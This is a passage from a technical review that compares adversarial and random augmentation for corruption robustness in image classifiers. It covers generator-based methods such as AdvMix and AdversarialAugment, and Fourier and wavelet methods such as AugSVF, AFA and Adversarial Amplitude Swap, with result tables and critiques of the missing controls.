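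Random draws are only as varied as the images the generator produces. When Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN mostly on zeros, it rarely produced the colours of the other digits. With this generator, RandMix fell to 97.63%, while AdvMix fell only to 98.79%.

A harder version of the experiment separated the methods much more clearly. The digits were now only red, green or blue, the classifier was linear, and the generator's training digits were almost all red in two of the three runs.

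| Digits used to train the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Colours equally common | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

AdvMix scores 85% however rare green and blue are, because it searches for the colours that the classifier gets wrong, while RandMix samples them only by chance. A worst-case search should help most when failures are rare in the random draws but common in the test, as they are here because the test colours are random.

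With a balanced generator, though, the search lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, which Gowal and colleagues suggest is because adversarial training can be unstable. The search may therefore do harm when the random draws already match the test data. Anyone who knew that the generator favoured red could draw the colours more evenly instead of searching.

The gradient may not account for all of the 31-point gap in the last row either. If the generator produces colours in the same proportions as its training digits, a single draw is green or blue 0.1% of the time, and five draws include at least one such colour 0.5% of the time. RandMix reached 83.18% with only 1% of rare colours, so keeping the hardest of five random draws might close much of the gap. Gowal and colleagues did not test that control.

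### Faces

The second experiment used CelebA, a set of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on each of four attributes, but did not name three of them because they are sensitive. The table includes CutMix as an ordinary random augmentation.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
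| CutMix | 97.18% | 90.88% | 85.67% | 78.50% |
| RandMix | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix beats RandMix on all four attributes, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. RandMix does no better than standard training on average, so random variety contributes almost nothing here, whereas it brought most of the gain with AugMix. However, CutMix matches AdvMix on the third attribute without a generator, and the published scores don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

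The search makes a far larger difference to worst-case accuracy. Gowal and colleagues attacked the trained classifiers with a longer search over the same fine codes. The smile detector trained with AdvMix kept 74.55% accuracy, versus 23.51% for RandMix and 18.60% for standard training. On the fourth attribute, AdvMix kept 47.95% and RandMix less than 1%.

Gowal and colleagues suspect that CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly in fine style, which would explain why searching over style improves ordinary accuracy. They also noticed that brighter skin and rosy cheeks make a standard classifier more likely to predict "smiling", perhaps because people smile more in flash photographs. An adversary that can change the lighting would break that association.

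None of the main experiments uses CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, so AdvMix's value against common corruptions is unknown. Applying it to ImageNet would also be difficult, because it needs a good generator whose latent code separates what matters to the label from what doesn't. Colour often matters to the label, for example in telling a lemon from an orange.

### AdversarialAugment: changing the generator's weights

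AdversarialAugment (AdA) needs no such separation. It starts from an image-to-image network, which takes in an image and returns a version of it. Calian and colleagues used four such networks. Two of them, EDSR and CAE, are the same trained networks that DeepAugment distorts with hand-written rules. The other two are a U-Net, trained to fill in deleted pixels, and a VQ-VAE, which compresses an image into entries from a learned codebook and rebuilds it.

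With their normal weights, these networks return roughly the image they received. Small changes to the weights shift the image's colours, and in CAE they also remove fine detail and add grid-like patterns. AdA searches for the weight changes that raise the classifier's loss on a particular image.

The limit on these changes is relative. If $\phi_i$ stands for the weights of layer $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change to them, AdA requires

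$$\max_i\;\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\;\le\;\nu .$$

The best setting on CIFAR-10 was $\nu=0.015$, which limits the change to each layer's weights to 1.5% of the weights' length. If a layer's weights have a length of 20, the change can have a length of at most 0.3. A single absolute limit for all layers would work badly, because a change that is negligible in one layer might overwhelm the weights in another.

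For each training image, the program then does the following:

1. For every layer, draw a change with a random direction and a random length between zero and the limit.
2. Run the image through the altered network and then through the classifier, and compute how the loss depends on each of the altered network's weights.
3. Move each weight a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink the change in any layer that exceeds its limit. Repeat this ten times on CIFAR-10, or three times with larger steps on ImageNet.
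4. Compare the resulting image with the original, and blend some of the original back in if they differ too much.
5. Train the classifier on the result.

Step 4 guards against images that have lost their object. It measures the distance between two images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares their brightness, contrast and local patterns. If the distance is above a threshold, the program tries nine blends of the two images, fits a curve to their distances, and uses the curve to choose the most altered blend that is still allowed. This is quick but approximate. The threshold was 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and a much looser 0.7 on ImageNet. Even when two images have similar pixel patterns, the label may no longer be right.

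The search also takes a lot of memory, because every image needs its own set of weight changes and EDSR alone has 1.37 million weights. Calian and colleagues could process only eight images at a time on each processor for CIFAR-10, and one at a time for ImageNet.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

All the CIFAR-10 networks in the next table are ResNet-50s that Calian and colleagues trained in 2021 with the same code and schedule. "All four" means that each of the four image-to-image networks altered a quarter of every batch. The figures are plain average errors in percent.

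| CIFAR-10-C mCE | No other augmentation | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdA | 29.37 | 12.26 | 11.94 | 7.99 |
| AdA, U-Net | 23.11 | 12.02 | 13.09 | 8.63 |
| AdA, EDSR | 15.47 | 9.40 | 12.37 | 7.83 |
| AdA, CAE | 29.15 | 20.20 | 27.98 | 20.09 |
| AdA, all four | 18.49 | 14.12 | 21.70 | 11.72 |

AdA with EDSR alone nearly halves the error of standard training, but it does worse than either AugMix or DeepAugment alone, which Calian and colleagues list as a limitation. Combining it with AugMix lowers the error from 12.26% to 9.40%. This makes sense because image-to-image networks mostly produce local changes, while AugMix can rotate and shift the whole picture.

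The results depend heavily on the choice of generator. CAE gives almost no improvement alone and badly hurts every combination that includes it, and the VQ-VAE is nearly as bad, so using all four networks is worse than using EDSR alone. Clean accuracy is 91.17% with standard training, 75.18% with CAE and 93.37% with EDSR. Both CAE and the VQ-VAE blur their images, and Calian and colleagues suspect that even a little blurring destroys too much of a 32 × 32 image.

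AdA also avoids a weakness of searching over pixels, which can raise the error on fog and low contrast. In the same experiments, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 reached an mCE of 17.42%, about two points worse than AdA with EDSR. It misclassified 33.9% of foggy images and 44.8% of low-contrast images, both more than standard training did, compared with 11.8% and 14.9% for AdA. Pixel search was far better on noise, with an average error of 13.9% compared with AdA's 26.8%. The comparison slightly favours AdA, because a radius of 0.5 is larger than the one that Kireev and colleagues found best.

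The best result in the table, 7.83%, was a record at the time. But it improves on AugMix and DeepAugment by only 0.16 points, and there are two reasons to doubt that the search caused even that small improvement.

One is the radius. Calian and colleagues repeated the best combination with five values of $\nu$:

| Limit $\nu$ | CIFAR-10-C mCE |
|---|---|
| No AdA | 7.99% |
| 0.0075 | 7.99% |
| 0.01125 | 8.41% |
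| 0.015 | 7.83% |
| 0.01875 | 8.06% |
| 0.0225 | 8.10% |

Only one of the five values beats the network without AdA. The scores also rise and fall as the radius limit grows, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the limit. The mCE of AdA with AugMix is 9.40% in the main results but 8.80% in a separate test of the classifier's stability, which hints at the same variation. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

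The other reason is that the gain comes from a single corruption. Error on pixelated images fell from 12.3% to 7.7%. Average error on the other 14 corruptions rose from 7.7% to 7.8%.

### Random weight changes

Calian and colleagues ran a random control for AdA. They trained on CIFAR-10 with EDSR alone and varied the number of search steps, using larger steps when there were fewer. With no steps, AdA keeps the random weight changes it starts from.

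| Search steps | Clean error | CIFAR-10-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.83% | 29.37% |
| 0 (random changes) | 8.99% | 28.35% |
| 2 | 7.87% | 17.91% |
| 4 | 6.99% | 14.91% |
| 6 | 6.83% | 15.94% |
| 10 | 6.63% | 15.47% |

Random changes improve on standard training by one point, while the full search improves on it by almost fourteen. Calian and colleagues conclude that random sampling isn't enough and that adversarial training appears necessary for the most robust models. Four search steps do as well as ten, so most of the benefit doesn't require a thorough search.

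The random and searched changes differ in size as well as direction. The random changes have lengths spread evenly between zero and the limit, so they average half the limit. The searched changes should nearly all reach the limit, because each search step moves every weight by a quarter of the limit for a typical layer. In such a layer with 10,000 weights, one step produces a total change 25 times the limit ($\sqrt{10{,}000}/4$), which the program then shrinks back to the limit.

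However, making the random changes as long as the searched ones would probably not help much. As with MaxUp's noisy copies, little of a random change lies along the gradient. EDSR has 1.37 million weights, so only about a thousandth of the change's length raises or lowers the loss. A random change of 1.5% therefore barely alters the image EDSR produces, and training on nearly unchanged images gives nearly the same result as standard training.

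The random control therefore shows that *small* random weight changes do not help. A fairer control would increase the random changes until they altered the images as much as the changes found by search, with the same SSIM safeguard to catch failures. Calian and colleagues did not try this. The closest comparison is with DeepAugment, which makes large random changes to EDSR and CAE. Its error is 11.94%, lower than the 15.47% for AdA with EDSR. When both are combined with AugMix, the errors are 7.99% for DeepAugment and 9.40% for AdA.

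DeepAugment is also an inexact control, because it distorts the activations as well as the weights, uses two generators, and keeps clean images in the training set. AdA is also more practical in one way, because nobody has to write distortion rules for each generator. But these results give no reason to think that searching over EDSR's weights makes better training images than large random distortions do.

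### Results on ImageNet-C

AdA looks much better on ImageNet-C. Calian and colleagues shrank the training images to 128 × 128 pixels to save computation and tested the ResNet-50s at 224 × 224. The scores are relative to AlexNet's.

| ImageNet-C mCE | No other augmentation | With AugMix | With DeepAugment | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AdA | 82.40 | 77.12 | 73.04 | 70.05 |
| AdA, EDSR | 79.59 | 73.59 | 65.62 | 64.31 |
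| AdA, all four | 75.03 | 72.27 | 65.54 | 62.90 |

Adding AdA with all four networks to AugMix and DeepAugment lowers the mCE by 7.15 points but also lowers clean accuracy from 71.57% to 69.26%. On its own, AdA with all four networks does better than AugMix but worse than DeepAugment.

The new generators account for only a small part of the improvement. DeepAugment already uses EDSR, and AdA with EDSR alone provides 5.74 of the 7.15 points. Adding CAE, the U-Net and the VQ-VAE provides the remaining 1.41. Using EDSR alone may be the better choice, because it gives a clean accuracy of 72.03%, slightly higher than without AdA.

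The remaining 5.74 points could come from the search, but AdA also makes new images for every update, whereas DeepAugment reuses a saved set. Distorting EDSR at random for every update would show how much of the gain comes from the new images, but there is no such control on ImageNet-C.

The scores for individual corruptions raise a further doubt. Adding AdA with all four networks to the two random methods changed the plain error rates as follows:

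| ImageNet-C error | AugMix and DeepAugment | With AdA, all four |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.2% | 36.3% |
| JPEG compression | 72.0% | 45.4% |
| Average of the other 13 | 52.0% | 50.4% |

Pixelation and JPEG compression account for 72% of the total reduction in error. On the other 13 corruptions, the average gain is 1.6 points, and performance on fog gets worse.

Part of the gain on JPEG compression comes from reversing an increase in error caused by the random methods. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to standard training raised the error on JPEG images from 55.9% to 72.0%. This may be because the networks were trained at one resolution and tested at another. Resizing an image changes its fine detail most, and pixelation and compression both disturb that detail. If so, AdA is correcting a problem that networks trained at full resolution have to a lesser degree.

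The resolution also makes the absolute scores misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at full size with the same two random methods and reached an mCE of 53.6, nine points better than AdA's best result. AdA's gain of seven points may therefore not carry over to full-size training.

### A generator trained on corruptions

A cleaner comparison of searched and random draws comes from a generator trained to imitate the corruptions themselves. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, gave a network pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The network, a conditional variational autoencoder, learned a code $z$ that describes the corruption, so that one code adds fog to an image and another blurs it. The allowed set contains every image that a code of limited length can produce:

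$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $g$ is the generator. The classifier then trains either on random codes or on codes found by PGD. Both versions use the same generator, and the random codes follow the distribution that the generator learned for realistic corruptions. Unlike AdA's random weight changes, they visibly alter the image.

Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 corruptions at their highest severity. They left out noise and held back three other corruptions for testing. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that searches the codes within a limit that includes about three quarters of the codes for real corruptions.

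| Training | 12 known corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random codes | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Searched codes | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Searched and random codes give nearly the same average accuracy, with searched codes slightly worse on the known corruptions and slightly better on the held-out ones. Under attack, searched codes are 12.2 points better. The generator itself is clearly useful, since random codes beat training on the original corrupted images in every column.

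A second experiment gave the same result. Its generator learned changes of lighting, and the task was to label the materials in a photograph. Average accuracy was 41.5% with random codes and 41.7% with searched ones. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 24.7% with random codes and 35.4% with searched ones.

The generator was trained on the test corruptions, which the benchmark forbids, so these scores aren't comparable with those of AugMix or AdA. Calian and colleagues still report them alongside their own mCE of 7.83%, quoting Wong and Kolter's results as 9.5% to 9.7%. Those figures match the errors on the 12 known corruptions, which exclude noise and appear only at full severity, so they aren't an mCE in the usual sense.

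AdA's best combination on CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern. Adding the search to AugMix and DeepAugment changed the average corruption error by only 0.16 points, but it raised accuracy under pixel attacks with a radius of 2/255 from 23.21% to 49.95%, even though AdA never trains on pixel attacks. In both cases the random augmentation was already strong, and the search mainly improved the worst case. Random draws did much worse than the search only where they rarely produced anything useful, as with the almost entirely red digits and the tiny changes to EDSR's weights.

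### Later generators

Newer generators rebuild images much more faithfully, which makes a search easier to control. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, use VQGAN, which replaces each patch of an image with the closest entry in a learned codebook and decodes the result. They call the entries visual words. Their method, DAT, searches for a pixel change that makes VQGAN pick different words:

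1. Pass the image through VQGAN to get a reconstruction.
2. Compute how the classifier's loss changes with the pixels of the reconstruction.
3. Add a small multiple of this gradient to the original image.
4. Pass the altered image through VQGAN again, and train the classifier on what comes out.

Choosing the closest codebook entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the reconstruction as identical to the original, so the gradient for one can be used for the other. Their method therefore doesn't need to backpropagate through VQGAN, whereas AdA backpropagates through its generators, and a single search step is enough.

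When added to DeepAugment and AugMix, DAT lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 53.55 to 50.82 and raised its clean accuracy from 75.82% to 77.10%. This is stronger evidence than AdA's seven-point gain, because the baseline matches the best score that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the same methods. DAT also lowered the mCE of ViT-Huge, a very large transformer, from 33.92 to 31.40, and that of a standard ResNet-50 without other augmentation from 76.70 to 74.16.

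These comparisons are between the same network trained with and without DAT, so the gains combine the effect of the search with the effect of training on VQGAN's reconstructions. The second effect could be large. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) gave a vision transformer VQGAN's codes as an extra input, with no adversarial search, and the transformer's mCE fell from 53.51 to 46.22. That method also changes the network's input at test time, so it isn't a direct control for DAT's search. A closer control would train on plain reconstructions, or on reconstructions of images with random pixel changes as large as DAT's adversarial ones.

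Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps, are now the standard image generators. Searching through one would take a lot of computation if the gradient had to pass through every step, though a shortcut like DAT's might avoid this. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) instead combines synthetic training images with changes of artistic style. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) lists ensembles, training recipes and the many extensions of AugMix in its overview of the field, but no search over a generator's codes or weights.

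## Perturbations in the Fourier domain

Any image is a sum of regular wave patterns, and a program can add, strengthen or shift one of them while leaving the others unchanged. These changes are much easier to describe and control than those an image generator makes. Researchers can then see which changes make a classifier fail, and train it on images changed in those ways.

### Waves, amplitude and phase

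For one colour channel $x$ with $N\times N$ pixels, the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains:

$$\mathcal F(x)[k,l]=\sum_{u,v}x[u,v]\,e^{-2\pi i(ku+lv)/N}=\mathcal A(x)[k,l]\;e^{\,i\mathcal P(x)[k,l]} .$$

Here $k$ and $l$ are the numbers of times the wave repeats across the image in each direction. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies correspond to fine texture and sharp edges. The amplitude $\mathcal A$ gives the strength of each wave, and the phase $\mathcal P$ gives the position of its crests. The inverse transform $\mathcal F^{-1}$ adds the waves together to recover the image.

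A Fourier-basis perturbation adds one wave, $a\cos(2\pi(ku+lv)/N+\varphi)$, to the image. Researchers usually measure its strength by its $\ell_2$ norm, which is $aN/\sqrt2$ on an $N \times N$ channel because a squared cosine averages one half. A wave of norm 4 on a 32 × 32 channel therefore has an amplitude of $4\sqrt2/32$, or about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It makes a plain grey area of value 0.5 vary between about 0.32 and 0.68, which produces clearly visible stripes.

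### Heat maps, fog and contrast

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues measured how sensitive classifiers are to such waves. They added a wave with an L2 norm of 4 to each channel of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency and direction. The resulting Fourier heat map shows the error rate for each wave as one point, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

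A normally trained Wide ResNet was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or on PGD examples made it much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the very lowest. The ImageNet map for Gaussian noise looked similar. On ImageNet, some single waves with an L2 norm of 24 (a peak of about 0.15 on a 224 × 224 channel) cut accuracy to below 10%, although the object remained easy to recognise.

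The maps suggest why both kinds of training help with some corruptions and hurt with others. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so most of it falls where the image has little. Blur mainly removes high frequencies. A network can become more robust to noise and blur by relying less on fine detail. But fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies that such a network relies on.

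The CIFAR-10-C accuracies fit this explanation. Yin and colleagues used speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost, so the averages differ slightly from those on the standard benchmark.

| Training (CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet) | Noise | Blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1% | 75.1% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.0% | 80.4% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
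| Adversarial training | 77.8% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Filter that removes high frequencies | 69.8% | 88.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% |
| AutoAugment | 81.7% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% |

The filter is the most direct evidence, because removing high frequencies reproduces the same pattern of gains and losses without adding noise or running a search. A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise also showed this pattern across 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise and fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog.

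Training on low-frequency noise does not necessarily make a network more robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise in which each frequency had the same typical strength as in fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its average accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and at the highest severity it fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two corruptions can therefore have the same average spectrum and still need different training. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry so much of their information at low frequencies.

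AutoAugment avoided the losses on fog and contrast, even without its brightness and contrast operations. Its varied image operations made the network fairly robust to low- and middle-frequency perturbations on ImageNet, though not to perturbations at every frequency.

### When a frequency search differs from a pixel search

Searching over Fourier coefficients instead of pixels gives a new method only if the perturbations are constrained differently, for example if phases may change but amplitudes may not. With suitable scaling, the Fourier transform preserves the $\ell_2$ norm of any perturbation, so the set of perturbations up to a given norm is the same in both domains, and so is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient ascent on Fourier coefficients, constrained only by that norm, would therefore find the same images as $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

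The frequencies that a pixel search perturbs also depend on the classifier. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a normally trained network spread almost evenly over all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained network concentrate at low frequencies. The adversary could use low frequencies throughout adversarial training, but the resulting network still lost accuracy on fog.

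### Adversarial Amplitude Swap

Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, restrict the search by discarding half of its result. They start from the premise that phase carries most of an image's meaning. They replaced the amplitudes of each CIFAR-10 training image with those of another, randomly chosen image and kept the original phases. Most people would struggle to recognise the resulting images, but a ResNet-50 trained only on them still classified 92.7% of clean test images correctly. When the labels came from the image that supplied the amplitudes, accuracy was 51.7%.

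Adversarial Amplitude Swap first runs PGD on the pixels, with ten steps and a radius of 8/255, to get an adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$. It then exchanges the amplitudes of the clean and adversarial images:

$$x_{\text{AA}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal A(x_{\text{adv}})\,e^{\,i\mathcal P(x)}\big),\qquad x_{\text{AP}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal A(x)\,e^{\,i\mathcal P(x_{\text{adv}})}\big).$$

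The adversarial-amplitude image $x_{\text{AA}}$ keeps the clean phases, and the adversarial-phase image $x_{\text{AP}}$ keeps the clean amplitudes. The classifier trains on one of these images instead of the PGD image. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022), an earlier version of the work, already found that adversarial amplitudes were more useful than adversarial phases.

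The swap makes the images much easier to classify. PGD images fooled a normally trained ResNet-18 in 99.9% of cases, adversarial-phase images in 76.4% and adversarial-amplitude images in only 37.8%. The method therefore trains on the amplitude changes left from a pixel attack after its phase changes are removed, rather than on the worst amplitudes that a search could find.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-50) | Clean | Under PGD attack | CIFAR-10-C |
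|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Random amplitudes | 92.7% | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| Random amplitudes, with clean images (APR-P) | 93.8% | 0.6% | 87.4% |
| PGD images | 82.8% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| Adversarial phases | 87.4% | 46.3% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial amplitudes | 89.1% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial amplitudes, with clean images | 89.3% | 60.4% | 85.7% |

Training with adversarial amplitudes raises corruption accuracy by 6.8 points over ordinary adversarial training and by half a point over standard training. Random amplitudes do better than adversarial ones, by 0.8 points without clean images and by 1.7 points with them. Searching for adversarial amplitudes helps only against adversarial attacks, to which networks trained with random amplitudes have almost no resistance.

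The random swap isn't an exact control, because another photograph's amplitudes change an image far more than PGD's amplitudes do. A closer control would swap in the amplitudes of an image with random pixel changes of the same size as PGD's. Tan and colleagues did not try this. They also did not tune the PGD radius, so the gain over adversarial training may simply come from using a weaker attack. They mention that Kireev and colleagues had already found that training with weaker attacks helps against corruptions.

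Tan and colleagues also argue that their method performs more evenly across corruptions, which should help with unfamiliar ones. Training with adversarial amplitudes gives average accuracies of 86.1% on noise, 85.1% on blur, 85.9% on weather and 85.7% on digital corruptions. Accuracy on fog is 81.7%, compared with 71% for ordinary adversarial training, so the swap removes much of that weakness. But the scores are even mainly because the highest ones are lower. The lowest is 81.4%, on glass blur, where a network trained with random swaps scores 81.5%. On contrast, adversarial amplitudes reach 84.4%, compared with 92.2% for standard training.

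None of these figures transfer well to other papers. Vaish and colleagues' normally trained ResNet-18 had the same clean accuracy, 94.15%, but scored 73.7% on CIFAR-10-C, more than 11 points below the standard network here. The figures for adversarial training are closer, and *Generalist++* (2025) reports 75.2% for a ResNet-18. The unusually strong standard network makes the gain from adversarial amplitudes look small, but it can't explain why random amplitudes did better in the same experiments.

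### Random waves inside AugMix

A simpler way to use frequencies is to add random waves. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added this to the operations that AugMix can draw. Each wave has a random frequency, direction, phase and strength, with a length of at most 2. They draw the frequency evenly from low to high, because picking evenly among all possible waves would mostly give high-frequency ones. They call the method AugSVF, after its spatial, "vision" and Fourier operations.

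They trained a Wide ResNet with different sets of operations, keeping AugMix's consistency loss and averaging over four random seeds:

| Operations | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 27.0% | 53.6% |
| Waves | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| Rotations, shears and shifts | 15.2% | 42.0% |
| Rotations, shears, shifts and waves | 11.6% | 38.6% |
| AugMix | 10.9% | 36.3% |
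| AugMix and four operations that overlap with the test | 10.9% | 35.5% |
| AugMix and waves (AugSVF) | 9.9% | 34.8% |

Adding random waves improves every set of augmentations. As a control, the second-last row adds brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes, and it does worse than adding waves, so the gain doesn't come just from using more operations. The gain over AugMix is largest on noise and digital corruptions, where it exceeds ten points for several of the most severe ones on CIFAR-100-C. Performance on contrast and impulse noise gets worse.

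AugSVF also defends against the most damaging wave, which normally requires a search. Soklaski and colleagues added every possible wave of length 2 to the whole CIFAR-10 test set, one at a time. With AugMix, the error averaged 28% across the waves and reached 83% for the worst one. With AugSVF, the average was 9% and the worst case 15%. The test waves had a phase that never occurred in training.

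### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

The waves in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* are the ones that nearly matched AugMax in its own network. Vaish and colleagues call the method Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA). For each colour channel $c$, it draws a frequency and direction uniformly and a strength $\sigma_c$ from an exponential distribution, which makes strong waves possible but rare. It then adds the wave $A_c$, which has length 1 before scaling, and clips the result:

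$$x^a_c=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c+\sigma_c A_c\big).$$

Vaish and colleagues call these randomly drawn images adversarial because they look unnatural and come from a different distribution than ordinary augmented photographs. To support this, they plot the features that a trained ResNet-50 computes for each kind of image. The features of the randomly drawn images resemble those of PGD images more than those of ordinary augmented images.

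The auxiliary part is a second route through the network. Wave images use their own normalisation layers, as in AugMax, and contribute a second classification loss. Vaish and colleagues compared this with training an ordinary ResNet-18 on wave images alone:

| Corruption accuracy | No waves | Waves, ordinary network | Waves, auxiliary route |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 73.7% | 83.3% | 88.2% |
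| CIFAR-100-C | 48.3% | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 23.9% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 32.9% | 33.3% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, training with the waves adds about ten points, and the auxiliary route adds another five. On ImageNet-C, almost all of the gain comes from the auxiliary route. But the auxiliary version also trains on images without waves, processes twice as many images per update, and uses AugMax's instance normalisation. Kireev and colleagues gained 4.5 points on CIFAR-10-C just by leaving half of each batch free of Gaussian noise, so clean images could account for much of the five-point difference.

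The Compact Convolutional Transformer (CCT) is a better test of the normalisation's effect because it has no batch normalisation to duplicate. AFA lowered its ImageNet-C mCE from 70.7 to 61.0, and from 58.6 to 52.8 when PRIME was the main augmentation. Separate normalisation layers can't explain either gain, although the extra images and the second loss might. A ResNet-50 with the extra layers improved by a similar amount, from 76.7 to 68.0.

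### Gradient ascent on wavelets and phases

Very few methods search over frequencies directly and report results on the corruption benchmarks. The closest is AdvWavAug, which Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain*, built on wavelets. A wavelet is a short wave with a position as well as a scale, so a program can change fine detail in one corner without touching the rest. If $z$ holds the wavelet coefficients of an image and $W^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into pixels, the search looks for the multipliers that raise the loss most:

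$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(\theta,\,W^{-1}(z\odot(1+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A coefficient of zero stays zero. The adversary can therefore strengthen or weaken detail that is already there, but it can't add speckles to an empty sky, as a pixel attack does. It takes one gradient step, with larger steps for finer detail, and trains in the AdvProp framework on both clean and altered images.

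| ImageNet-C mCE | Standard | Faint Gaussian noise | Pixel search (AdvProp) | Wavelet search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 63.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Swin-Tiny | 67.0 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 56.1 |
| Swin-Small | 61.1 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 48.9 |

The wavelet search beats the pixel search by 5.8 and 8.0 points on the two Swin networks, which are transformers. On the ResNets, the difference ranges from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.9. Both methods search, so these results show that the search space matters, at least for transformers, but they don't show that searching itself matters.

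The Gaussian noise was far too weak to be a strong baseline. Its standard deviation was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, whereas Rusak and colleagues had found 0.5 best for a ResNet-50. Yet it still lowered mCE by 1.4 to 3.8 points, probably because AdvProp's second route helps even when the images on it are almost clean. If so, part of the gain in the last two columns also comes from the second route and not from an adversary. Liu and colleagues do not report a network trained with random multipliers on the wavelet coefficients, which would be the natural control.

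They argue that the wavelet search works because its images stay close to real photographs, while pixel attacks produce unrealistic noise that is less useful for training. Their results from mixing the two only partly support this. Replacing some wavelet examples with pixel attacks worsened the mCE of both Swin networks, by 4.5 points in one case, but slightly improved it for all three ResNets.

Work from 2026 includes a search over true Fourier coefficients. *PhaseAT* (2026) transforms an image's brightness channel, keeps every amplitude, and uses gradient ascent to shift the phases within a fixed limit:

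$$X'=|X|\,e^{\,i(\angle X+\delta)} ,$$

where $X$ is the spectrum, $\angle X$ its phases and $\delta$ the shifts. This is the opposite of training on adversarial amplitudes, because it attacks the part of the image that Tan and colleagues want to protect. The method aims at medical images from sources not seen in training, so it doesn't settle which choice is better for fog or JPEG compression.

### Range of frequencies or adversarial choice

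No published test on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C seems to compare a search over Fourier coefficients with random changes to the same coefficients. Indirect evidence suggests that covering a range of frequencies matters more than choosing the perturbations adversarially. Random waves produce large gains without a search, and in the one experiment that tried both random and adversarial amplitudes, the random ones did better.

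An adversarial search over single waves would also find little that random sampling misses. Ignoring phase and strength, a 32 × 32 channel has at most 544 different waves. AugSVF makes two altered copies of each of the 50,000 training images and applies about six operations to each copy, one in ten of which is a wave. Each pass through the data therefore uses about 60,000 waves, an average of about 110 for each possible wave. Random sampling misses rare failures in large search spaces, but this one is small enough to cover completely.

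Covering every frequency is not enough, because Gaussian noise does that too and still hurts performance on fog. The difference may be how concentrated the perturbation is. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically has a length of only 0.1 along any one wave, while AugSVF can put a length of 2 into a single wave before mixing. AugSVF also draws low frequencies as often as high ones. Training on waves from one narrow band at a time would show whether the range of frequencies matters, but neither the AugSVF paper nor the AFA paper includes that experiment.

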